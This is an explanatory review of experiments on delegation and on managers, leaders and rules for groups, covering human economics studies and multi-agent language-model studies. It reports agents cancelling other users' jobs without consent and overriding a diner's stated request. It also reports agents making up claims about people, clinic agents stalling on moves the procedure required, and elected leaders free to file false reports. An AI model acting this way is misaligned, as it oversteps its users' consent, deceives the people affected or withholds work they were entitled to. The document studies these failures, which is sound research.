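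In three experiments reported in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants repeatedly decide how much money to share with a recipient, or hire someone else to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when a hired representative decided, and in many cases they got close to nothing. Hamman and colleagues argue that people may delegate to avoid taking direct responsibility for a selfish choice.

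Delegation made groups more cooperative in the elections but made people more selfish here. I don't think these results conflict, because in both cases the decision-maker served whoever had appointed them.

 

All nine people whose tokens were at stake could vote in the elections, so a candidate who made everyone contribute suited most of the voters. The recipients had no say in the hiring, and a representative who gave money away had little to offer the person doing the hiring. The same reasoning explains the five-to-four coalition, whose manager needed only five votes.

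On the compute night, the agents for Nadia, Viktor and Rosa could outvote Omar's and elect a manager that gives his checks no tokens. An agent that bargains for a single researcher is closer to the hired representative. Nadia might give up a few tests if she had to take the tokens from Omar in person, but an agent told to finish her tests may never offer her that choice.

### A manager who must take the same as everyone else

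Another approach is to restrict the manager so tightly that its selfishness does no harm. In *Solving conflict over common pool resources through delegation to a stakeholder* (Bayle, Farolfi and colleagues, 2024), three players share a resource. Each proposes how much to extract, and they then vote on the three proposals together. If the vote fails, the experimenters pick one player at random to set a single extraction level for all three.

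An earlier presentation of the experiment, *Solving Conflicts over Common-pool Resources through Stakeholder Delegation* (2023), includes a worked example from which the payoffs can be calculated. If all three players extract 4 units, the best level for the group, each gets 181.6 points. Without regulation, the equilibrium is 6 units each, which gives each player 161.2 points. Players have a strong incentive to extract more than the group's best level, since one who extracts 8 units while the others extract 4 gets 208.8 points and leaves the others with 154.4 each.

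Under the equal-extraction rule, a manager can't take 8 without making the others take 8 too, and then everyone gets only 100. Even a completely selfish manager should therefore choose 4, or the nearest level available, since the manager has to choose a level between the lowest and highest proposals.

The 2023 results cover 126 people in 42 groups. The gap between the equilibrium and the best level of total extraction is 6 units, and the mechanism reduced a group's total by about 3.8. The reduction was 4.8 units when approval had to be unanimous and 2.4 when a majority was enough. Much of the improvement came before any manager took over, because players proposed extracting less when they knew the others could reject their proposals.

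When managers did decide, 81% chose the efficient level and 17% chose to extract too much, despite having good incentives. Some of those who extracted too much had misunderstood the game. Others understood it but had made the highest proposal, and Bayle and colleagues suggest they may have been retaliating.

Equal treatment suits players with identical needs. On the compute cluster, an equal split would give each researcher 25 million tokens, enough for 13 of Nadia's 40 tests, four of Viktor's experiments and 13 of Omar's checks. Rosa's build would be 65 million tokens short. Nobody could accuse the manager of favouritism, but Nadia wouldn't have the evidence she needs on Monday.

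### Moving to the group that punishes

Voting a manager out is a form of voice. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach instead studied movement between groups, in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) also describes the experiment. In each of 30 rounds, 84 people chose between two communities, neither of which had anyone in charge. In both, each member had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common pot. In one community, members could also spend 1 token to deduct 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

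Only 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions in the first round. They punished one another so heavily that they earned 38.1 on average, compared with 44.4 in the other community. But from round 5, people who contributed a lot in the community with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the other community. By the last round, 93% of participants had joined the community with sanctions and were contributing an average of 19.4 of their 20 tokens, while contributions in the other community had fallen to zero.

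Moving also changed how people behaved. When participants switched to the community with sanctions, 80% raised their contributions, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Cooperative people finding each other can therefore explain only part of the result.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people at seven European laboratories. The results at five of them met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. The results in Oxford and Warsaw were in the same direction but weaker, and in Oxford only 64% of participants were in the community with sanctions at the end. The initial reluctance did not recur, since more than half of participants at every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round. Participants did have early losses again, which lasted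 about ten rounds in Valencia.

In the model of managers restrained by exit, each member of a larger group has less protection. Peers who can punish cope with a large group more easily than members whose only defence is to leave, because more people share the expense of punishing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, so in a community of twelve a free-rider gains about 17 tokens by keeping all 20. The other eleven can cancel this gain by spending six tokens between them.

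These participants found the better set of rules under favourable conditions, since they could move for free in every round and see both communities' results before choosing. The experiment had no manager who gained by exploiting members, so it doesn't show whether the threat of departure would restrain one. Lo Iacono and colleagues say future experiments should include centralised sanctioning as an alternative.

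Two further experiments in Gürerk's thesis come closer to that case. In one, new participants chose a community after learning how earlier groups had fared. They were less reluctant to join the community with punishment, and reached full cooperation sooner and with smaller losses. In the other, each team had a leader who could choose between rewarding and punishing teammates. Almost all leaders began with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishment. Cooperation collapsed under leaders who used rewards, while teams kept contributing at a high level under leaders who used punishment.

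Chávez, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions*, studied how large a group people form when they have to defend a resource together. They ran the experiment with Chilean university students and fishers who already held shared rights to a stretch of coast. Coalition members paid to watch for poachers, and the government imposed the penalties. When monitoring was cheap, the fishers often formed a single coalition of everyone. Coalitions tended to be smaller when monitoring was more expensive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, coalitions were significantly smaller and more numerous in decentralised settings without monitoring.

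This fits the prediction that easy monitoring supports larger groups, but for a different reason. The fishers were watching outsiders, whereas the members in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model have to watch their own manager.

### Programmed delegates and trained managers

Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), had people delegate to simple programs in a group game. Group members contribute towards a shared target over several rounds, and if they miss it, they will probably lose whatever they have kept. Groups cooperated more and reached the target more often when every participant delegated the whole game to a program. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people with programs. Participants also wrongly expected the programs to contribute less than people would.

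The researchers suggest that delegation worked as a commitment. Someone who plays in person may stop contributing after seeing another member hold back, but a program chosen in advance carries on. This lock-in was useful because each program served only the person who had chosen it, and no single agent decided for the group. Under a self-interested manager, lock-in gives the manager more time to exploit the group's members.

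In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues put an AI in charge of a group's money. Players with unequal starting funds decided how much to invest jointly, and the AI divided the proceeds. The researchers had trained it to win votes. Players tried the AI's method and one designed by people, and a majority preferred the AI's, which reduced the initial inequality and penalised free-riders.

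In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues trained an AI to maximise the players' total return. The AI handed out resources from a common pool, and the players chose how much to give back. It was more generous when the pool was fuller, and it temporarily gave less to players who hadn't reciprocated. This approach produced a larger and more equal surplus than the alternatives. After studying the AI's behaviour, the researchers wrote a similar method that they could explain to players, and the players preferred it to the AI.

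Neither AI had interests of its own, so these results concern how well a neutral manager can learn its job. Its objective still matters, because a manager trained to win a majority could in principle learn to neglect a minority, as the elected manager with five loyal voters did. One trained to maximise the total may accept very unequal shares, like the team lead on the compute cluster.

### What changes when the participants are AI agents

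Findings that depend on the payoffs should carry over to AI agents more readily than findings that depend on human character. A manager that must take the same amount as everyone else has a selfish reason to choose well, whether it is a student in Montpellier or a software agent. The elections, however, worked because some people were willing to pass up money they could easily have taken, so that result should carry over less readily.

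They also needed candidates who differed. If all nine candidates are copies of one language model with similar instructions, agents who vote out a bad manager may elect another. The same problem affects peer punishment. In Gürerk's experiment, about 13% of participants both contributed heavily in the first round and paid to punish those who didn't, and this minority established the norm. If such people are spread at random, about four in five groups of twelve will have at least one, whereas a group of twelve identical agents may have twelve or none.

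An AI agent's instructions can partly take the place of the character of the participants in these experiments. A developer can tell a manager to treat everyone fairly, while an experimenter who told a participant to do so would spoil the result. But an agent instructed to get the most for one user starts in the same position as the hired representative, and it may not share the reluctance that makes people less selfish when they decide in person.

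Reputation is harder to compare. The participants were anonymous, so a manager who cheated in the laboratory faced no consequences after the session. A company that sells AI managers may be more careful because it could lose customers. Voters in the experiments did, however, know how each candidate had behaved in the first five rounds, which helped them find good managers. Agents voting on a manager they had never met, or one that had restarted under a new name, would not have that information.

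## Experiments that compare a manager with separate agents on shared tasks

Researchers can run language-model agents through the same night twenty times with a manager and twenty times without one. The compute night with Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa is one of 77 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues used for such comparisons. In the others, larger groups share a cluster, developers compete for time on test machines, patients call a fully booked clinic, and friends or colleagues place a joint order or booking. In each scenario, the researchers compared a coordinator with two kinds of team in which every user has their own agent. Agents can write to one another in a messaging team but not in a silent team. The experiments used up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

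### The shared compute budget

In the 25 compute scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers share one night's tokens. A run's score is the total value of the jobs finished by the deadline, as a percentage of the value of the best set of jobs that would have fit the budget. Paliskara and colleagues chose job values that match the priorities in the researchers' messages, but the agents saw only the messages.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
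|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Messaging team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Teams of separate agents do much better when they can message each other, but they still get less than half as much done as a coordinator running on the same model. The choice of model matters about as much as the choice between a team and a coordinator, since a Sonnet 5 coordinator does only slightly better than an Opus 5 team.

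The coordinator did better in all 22 scenarios with usable Opus 5 data, and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios with each of the other models. These counts hardly depend on the exact values used for scoring. When Paliskara and colleagues rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same order of priority, the counts usually changed by at most two.

One problem is that many agents in large teams never try to change a job. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents in teams of four tried at some point, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% to 10%, or an average of fewer than two agents per team of sixteen. Larger teams also scored lower, and the decline was associated with low participation, late starts and, most strongly, tokens used on jobs that never finished. But the larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline.

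GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or scaled down other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times a run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. An agent that cancels other people's jobs is in effect appointing itself manager. The users who lost their jobs would probably object, but when some jobs have to be cut, even an unauthorised cut can raise the total score.

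Paliskara and colleagues also measured how evenly the four users fared in the smaller scenarios. They used Jain's index, which divides the square of the summed outcomes by the number of users times the sum of the squared outcomes. For four users, it ranges from 0.25, when one user gets everything, to 1, when all do equally well. Opus 5 spread outcomes more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, but an even spread isn't always desirable. If each outcome is the share of the value that the user's own jobs could have produced, running all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments gives an index of only about 0.5, because Omar and Rosa get nothing.

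### Adding a team lead

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead that either had sole control of the jobs or acted as an adviser. Both kinds of lead had instructions to commit to an allocation within fifteen minutes.

Some leads were also instructed to "rank strictly by value per unit of resource". Under this instruction, a helpful or candid agent could correct the lead's estimates but could not earn extra tokens for being helpful. The instruction also described giving a team nothing as a normal outcome. This matters because a language model that tends to please everyone may give each team too little to finish its work.

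Every version of the lead beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With the instruction to rank by value, both kinds of lead also beat the coordinator in scenarios with four and eight users, but not in those with sixteen. One likely reason is that a coordinator starts with all sixteen requests, while a lead has to collect information from sixteen separate agents. Two more instructions, one about releasing reserved tokens in time and one telling agents not to argue with the allocation, changed the average score by less than one point.

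The comparison with the coordinator isn't quite fair, because the coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone" and included nothing about ranking by value or avoiding equal shares. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have done just as well. Technical failures also removed many of the Sonnet 5 runs. For the lead with sole control and the ranking instruction, only 79 of 200 four-user runs were usable.

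Advice changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, but the advisory leads succeeded with agents whose users had told them to go along with their lead's decisions. The lead evidently didn't need to take away the agents' tools. It may have given the agents a ranking that everyone could follow, in which case the ranking alone might have been enough.

### Knowing the priorities without a lead

The merge queue is one way to test this. Four developers each want a fix to go into shared software before a release freezes. Every fix must first pass automated tests, and there are only one or two machines to run them. In the hardest scenario, testing all four fixes takes 130 minutes on a single machine, but the release freezes in 105 minutes. The first fix closes a security hole, the second unblocks two customer launches, and the third stops files from getting corrupted. The best plan drops the fourth,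 which corrects some formatting.

Averaged over three scenarios, messaging teams delivered about 80% of the best possible value and coordinators about 92%. Both were told to deliver the most valuable set of fixes. But when two fixes went in, coordinators put the more valuable one first 97% to 100% of the time, while teams did so only 19% to 49% of the time. Coordinators could work out the order because they had all four developers' messages to compare.

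Paliskara and colleagues then tried various combinations of leads and rules. These are the results for the hardest scenario:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Messaging team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead that has no written guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the priority order, no lead | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the owner of the last fix must stand down | 83% | 95% |
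| Team and lead that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Same, and the lead's first message drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |
| Team that must rank fixes by what is at stake, no lead | 100% | 59% |

Teams did worse with an unguided lead than with no lead. For Opus 5, telling the agents the order was enough. Adding a lead that also knew the order cut the score by more than half, and only an instruction to drop the last fix immediately brought it back up. Sonnet 5 teams did well without a lead once the rule stated who had to stand down. Across all three scenarios, the best rule without a lead scored 96% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5, while the best lead scored 97% for both.

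The arrangements that include a priority order or a ranking by stakes had at most five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little. Oddly, the stand-down rule also helped Sonnet 5 a lot but seems to have hurt Opus 5. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a team needs someone in command while it works.

Clear rules don't remove authority altogether. A release manager with the authority to set the priority order had already ranked the formatting fix last, and its owner's agent accepted this. A clear rule can therefore be a manager's decision made in advance. It saves time under a deadline, but somebody still has to make it, and that person can favour one of the developers.

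The task in the last row of the table comes closer to a collective decision, because the agents had to rank the fixes themselves. The ranking was by the harm each developer expected from missing the release, divided by the testing time still needed. Opus 5 teams averaged 96% over the three scenarios, and Sonnet 5 teams 85%. This rule gives an agent a reason to exaggerate what its own user stands to lose. It worked here, but the agents mostly seem to have described the stakes honestly, or at least honestly enough to get the order right.

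### Better instructions in the clinic

In the clinic, 17 to 52 patients phone on the same morning, each with their own agent. The calendar is full, so giving an urgent patient an appointment means moving a routine one. A run counts as a success for a patient who gets an appointment by the deadline, provided the patient whose appointment was moved also gets a new one.

In half of the scenarios, a single call contains all the relevant facts. In the rest, several callers each know only some of them. For example, a 77-year-old man who takes a blood thinner phones to move next week's blood test. An hour later, his daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put him on an antibiotic. The two drugs interact, so he needs the test today.

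When the facts were scattered, coordinators did better than messaging teams for every model. The gap ranged from about 8 points for Qwen3.8-max to 36 for GPT-5.6-sol. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's gap shrank to 4 points. Teams whose agents could read shared patient notes but not message each other did at least as well as messaging teams for four of the five models, and Opus 5 did 11.5 points better without messages.

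Missing information explains only some of the failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient with scattered facts, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning. The agents typically offered a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment, even though the clinic's procedure required it.

Paliskara and colleagues therefore gave the agents more specific instructions. Agents had to offer urgent patients more than advice or a place on a waiting list, act on news about a patient even if it came from another caller, and book the appointment before ending the call. Over all 24 scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The success rate of Sonnet 5 teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for the coordinator.

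These teams had no one in charge and beat the coordinator by a wide margin. But the coordinator didn't get the new instructions, just as it didn't get the lead's instructions in the compute scenarios. In both settings, the side with better instructions won. The clinic results may understate what separate agents can do, because Paliskara and colleagues had selected scenarios that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could handle well.

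### When neither a lead nor a rule is enough

The personal-assistant scenarios are less encouraging for both approaches. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant booking or a trip, and one person has a particular request. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks in a note that the group not spend the budget on a certified gluten-free main course for him, because two gluten-free side dishes will do. An order that follows his note costs $91.90, so almost any other change would put it over budget.

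Coordinators honoured the request in 88% of runs with Opus 5 and 75% with Sonnet 5, compared with 44% and 37% for messaging teams. In most team runs, at least one agent went against the request, for example by removing the item or adding one that the person had declined. Paliskara and colleagues also used a language model to look for made-up claims about people, and it flagged at least one in more than half of the Claude teams' runs, but they did not check the model against human judgement.

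Written rules required agents to message one another before changing someone else's items and to wait until everyone had ordered before checking out. These rules raised the success rate to 58% and 61%, still well below the coordinator's. Even with these rules, the agents made over 90% of their harmful changes to another person's items before hearing from that person's agent.

Appointing a lead agent made almost no difference when Paliskara and colleagues reran failed runs. With checkout restricted to one agent, 47% of the Opus 5 reruns succeeded, compared with 46% when the setup was unchanged. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 29% and 30%. However, this lead controlled only checkout and had no better information about what people wanted.

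The problem was timing. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the agent hadn't received it by checkout, because the software delivered new messages only at the start of a turn. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of the failed Sonnet 5 runs. Neither a rule that agents could break nor a lead with too little information had solved the problem.

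### Identical agents and an idle server

Good information can cause trouble when similar agents respond to it in the same way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. The agents couldn't message one another.

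When agents running on one of OpenAI's models could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 went to server A. The ten that A turned away then all went to server B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Agents that couldn't see the request counts finished sooner.

In another test, server A had failed and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as down. Nine agents remained, with one round to go. After seeing a record of a successful request to A, every agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A. Server B sat idle, and the group finished six jobs when it could have finished eight. An agent could have raised its chance of success from two in three to 100% by switching to B. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left capacity unused after agents shared successes like this.

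A manager could fix this by sending seven agents to A and two to B. Ezaki and colleagues found a simpler fix that worked for some models, which was to give each agent a number without saying what it was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, agents with different numbers spread across the servers and completed more jobs than agents with the same number. The overall preference for A hardly changed, but the agents stopped moving together.

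Even choosing at random would help. If each of the nine agents had chosen A with 75% probability, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. A manager adds little when the agents' needs are interchangeable. But on the compute night, somebody has to decide whose work matters more, and that can't be decided at random.

### Diffusion of responsibility

The compute teams in which most agents did nothing resemble human groups with *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. John Darley and Bibb Latané studied it in 1968 by testing how bystanders respond to an emergency. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude agents that share one goal.

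In the main task, agents build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It can't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

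A single agent leaned towards catching cases. A team of nine agents running on the same model caught 59 percentage points fewer with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points fewer with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The gap was small for two older or weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

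These teams already had a project manager, which divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. This left nobody responsible for whether the finished program missed patients. Compared with a single agent, teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing cases, and to fix the problem when they did notice.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. Reviews of each coder's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had orders to look for safety problems. Nor did telling every coder that they were personally responsible, or requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. Two things worked better. One was naming a coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it. The other was a document, written by the project manager before the work began, that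 set out the safety requirements. The table shows the average results for five models:

| Arrangement | Gain over ordinary team, sepsis (points) | Gain over ordinary team, news (points) | Share of sepsis gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
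| Lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |

The last column suggests that the lead and the document work differently. The lead seems to help by getting agents to test, notice problems and fix them, since its benefit mostly disappears when the runs being compared did these things to the same extent. The document hardly changed how often agents did them, and probably made each coder more cautious instead. Srinivasan and colleagues observed these behaviours but didn't assign them, so the percentages don't prove causation. On the news task, the same behaviours explained little of the gap, and the document had a larger effect than the lead.

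The combination was the most reliable remedy on both tasks. It also did best when the teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an independent ethics lead replaced the safety lead. Authority seems to help most when the agent holding it knows exactly what to use it for. In the merge queue, too, a lead with no guidance did harm, while a lead with a clear order did well if it acted on the order at once.

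Telling every agent to take responsibility failed on the sepsis task, but giving every agent detailed instructions worked in the clinic. This may be because each clinic agent had its own patient, so the instructions could specify what it should do next. No single coder was solely responsible for the finished sepsis program, so each of the eight could leave that duty to the others.

### Tasks on which a centre helps or hurts

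Other studies of agents with a shared goal also find that no single structure is best. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim et al., 2025), which Paliskara and colleagues cite, compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Central coordination helped most with financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at the same time. Teams without a central coordinator did slightly better at browsing the web. On tasks whose steps depend on one another, coordination lowered accuracy and a single agent did best.

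Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. The choice of structure changed results by up to 13 percentage points, and the better structure depended on the task. In another test, on 23 very hard maths problems, agents working independently solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that explored several approaches and had a team check each promising answer solved 78%. All of them ran on GPT-6.1 Sol, so the improvement came from how the agents divided and checked the work.

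*Inside an Agent Team*, an analysis of 1,902 coding runs, found no reliable gain from simply naming one agent the coordinator. The other agents didn't start sending their messages through it. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) found that flat teams tended to do better than hierarchical ones on four tests of common sense and social reasoning.

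*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026) describes teams of agents that worked out their own roles and phases of discussion from a few dozen practice problems. On five maths and physics tests, the teams averaged 66.7%, compared with 48.8% for their strongest member alone and 58.7% for that member when given as much computing as the team. The gains were largest where a team could recognise a correct argument once a member had made it.

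That condition helps explain why conflicts of interest are harder to settle without a manager. Four agents can agree that a proof is right by checking it, but Nadia's and Viktor's agents have no similar way to settle whether a launch decision matters more than a paper, and their users want different answers.

### Managers with nothing to gain

None of the managers in these experiments had interests of its own. Even the safety lead, which was one of the coders, shared its team's goal. The agents also could not leave their teams, so a team with a poor lead had to keep it until the run ended.

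A group score would also be a poor way to detect a biased manager. A manager that always favoured Nadia would score very well on the compute night, and its bias would show only on nights when someone else's work mattered more. Similarly, a higher total doesn't show whether the agents that cancelled other users' jobs were helping the group or clearing space for their own user.

The results here concern a manager that has the same goals as the group, so self-interested and elected managers need separate experiments. Even with shared goals, a clear set of priorities often helped as much as the manager did.

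## Experiments in which agents appoint or elect a manager

In the experiments on shared tasks, researchers chose the manager. Three studies from 2026 let the agents choose instead, and each study below gives the winner more freedom than the one before. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), agents vote on a mediator that can only carry out its published rule. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), they elect a leader that announces a policy but can't enforce it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), they elect a manager that can punish and reward the others as it sees fit.

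| Study | Models tested | What the winner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B | Act for agents that delegate, by a fixed rule |
| Faulkner and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Propose a policy and report on the results |
| Seyedin and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3, Qwen Plus | Punish and reward at its own discretion |

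Newer models have superseded all the models tested. GPT-4o, the only one used in all three studies, dates from May 2024. Seyedin and colleagues say they chose the strongest generally available model from each company, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2 when they ran their tests in June 2026.

### Voting on a mediator's rule

Tewolde and colleagues used four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player public goods game. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns that price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points. They gave the actions neutral labels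 to stop models from reciting what they had read about famous games, but Gemini 3 Flash still recognised the prisoner's dilemma from the payoffs.

An agent proposes a mediator by listing the action that the mediator will play if one player delegates, if two do, and so on. The agents then vote, and each decides whether to delegate to the winner.

The researchers tried every combination of models. The next table scales payoffs so that 0 is the average when everyone defects and 1 is the average when everyone cooperates. "Repetition" means that the same players meet again and remember their last three rounds, and "contracts" means that they can agree on payments for particular actions.

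| Game | No mechanism | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Public goods (three players) | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Mediation recovers most of what the players lose by defecting. Contracts do better overall without putting anyone in charge, although something still has to enforce the payments. Almost all of their lead comes from the public goods game, and in the other games the two mechanisms are within about 0.04 of each other.

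The number of players probably explains this. Under the standard rule, the mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates, so a single agent that doesn't delegate stops the mediator from cooperating on behalf of the rest. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even after a good mediator had won the vote. If each player is drawn at random from the six models, at least one of those two appears in 56% of pairs and 70% of groups of three.

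GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without a mechanism but the least successful with a mediator, scoring 0.24 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored at least 0.85. In some cases it concluded that delegating was its best option but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This also matters for the two election studies, which both rely partly on GPT-4o.

Tewolde and colleagues also tested reputation, with agents meeting a new partner each round and seeing that partner's record. Cooperation rose only to 0.32, and it was 0.23 when agents could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. These models made poor use of such information, although public records of managers' behavior should in theory make bad managers easier to avoid.

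### What happens when better-scoring models spread

These averages give each model an equal share of the population. Tewolde and colleagues then used *replicator dynamics* to simulate users switching to models that earn more. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows if it scores better than average against the current population and shrinks if it scores worse. The models themselves do not learn during the simulation. With the researchers' step size, a model that always earned 0.1 points less than another would end with less than a ten-thousandth of the other's share.

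Selection helps only where cooperating is already advantageous. The average rose from 0.70 to 1.00 under mediation, and reached 1.00 under contracts and 0.99 under repetition. With no mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because the few agents that cooperated lost out to those that exploited them.

The figure of 1.00 applies to a population in which models that handle mediators badly have almost disappeared. That could happen in a market where users can compare results and switch models easily. It is less likely on the compute night, where Omar may be using whichever model his team pays for and the other three have to work with it.

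### How good the proposed mediators were

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, Qwen3-30B's often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

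One sample prompt in the paper shows a winning mediator that cooperates even when only one player delegates, so delegating to it would be a mistake. But a group needs only one sound proposal, as long as the agents can recognise it. In most games, at least one mediator won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, although the public goods game fell outside this range.

The vote lets the agents check the rule before they rely on it. They don't vote again, and have little need to, because the mediator can't depart from its rule. An agent would also struggle to propose a rule that favours itself, because the mediator plays the same action for everyone who delegates.

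That restriction makes the rule fair but very crude. A mediator that only counts its clients and treats them all alike couldn't run Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments while dropping Omar's checks. To get that result, the agents would have to propose and compare much longer rules, each of which would favour somebody.

### Electing a leader without powers

In AgentElect, a simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, eight agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each agent earns $1,000 per ton it catches. After each month's fishing, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the lake's capacity. The simulation ends after six months, or earlier if the stock falls below 5 tons. At the average factor of 2, a full lake can recover from a total catch of 50 tons, or 6.25 tons per agent.

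Four of the eight agents are candidates. Each month, they write agendas setting out their principles, fishing quotas and plans for enforcement. Voters read the agendas in random order, and the candidate with the most votes becomes leader. All eight agents then privately decide how much to catch. Afterwards, the leader sees each agent's true catch, writes a report, which may be false, and opens a discussion of up to 50 messages. The agents carry what they remember into the next month.

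Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates, but not the voters, different characters based on *social value orientation*, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. Altruistic candidates put others first, while prosocial ones want everyone to do well, including themselves. Individualistic candidates care only about their own catch, and competitive ones also want the others to catch less.

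Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare (the group's total catch) than groups with no leader, and survived 128.6% longer. A simple average of their detailed results gives smaller gains, about 43% in welfare and 58% in survival time. The next table shows that average, which covers all the models, groups of eight and twenty agents, and instructions that either asked for honesty or allowed deception. The highest equality score, 1, means that every agent catches the same amount.

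| Leadership | Total catch (tons) | Months survived, out of 6 | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected each month | 172 | 4.7 | 0.74 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 188 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 170 | 5.3 | 0.88 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 141 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
| No leader | 120 | 3.0 | 0.78 |

A total of 100 tons and survival of one month mean that the agents emptied the lake in the first month, as they did under almost every competitive leader.

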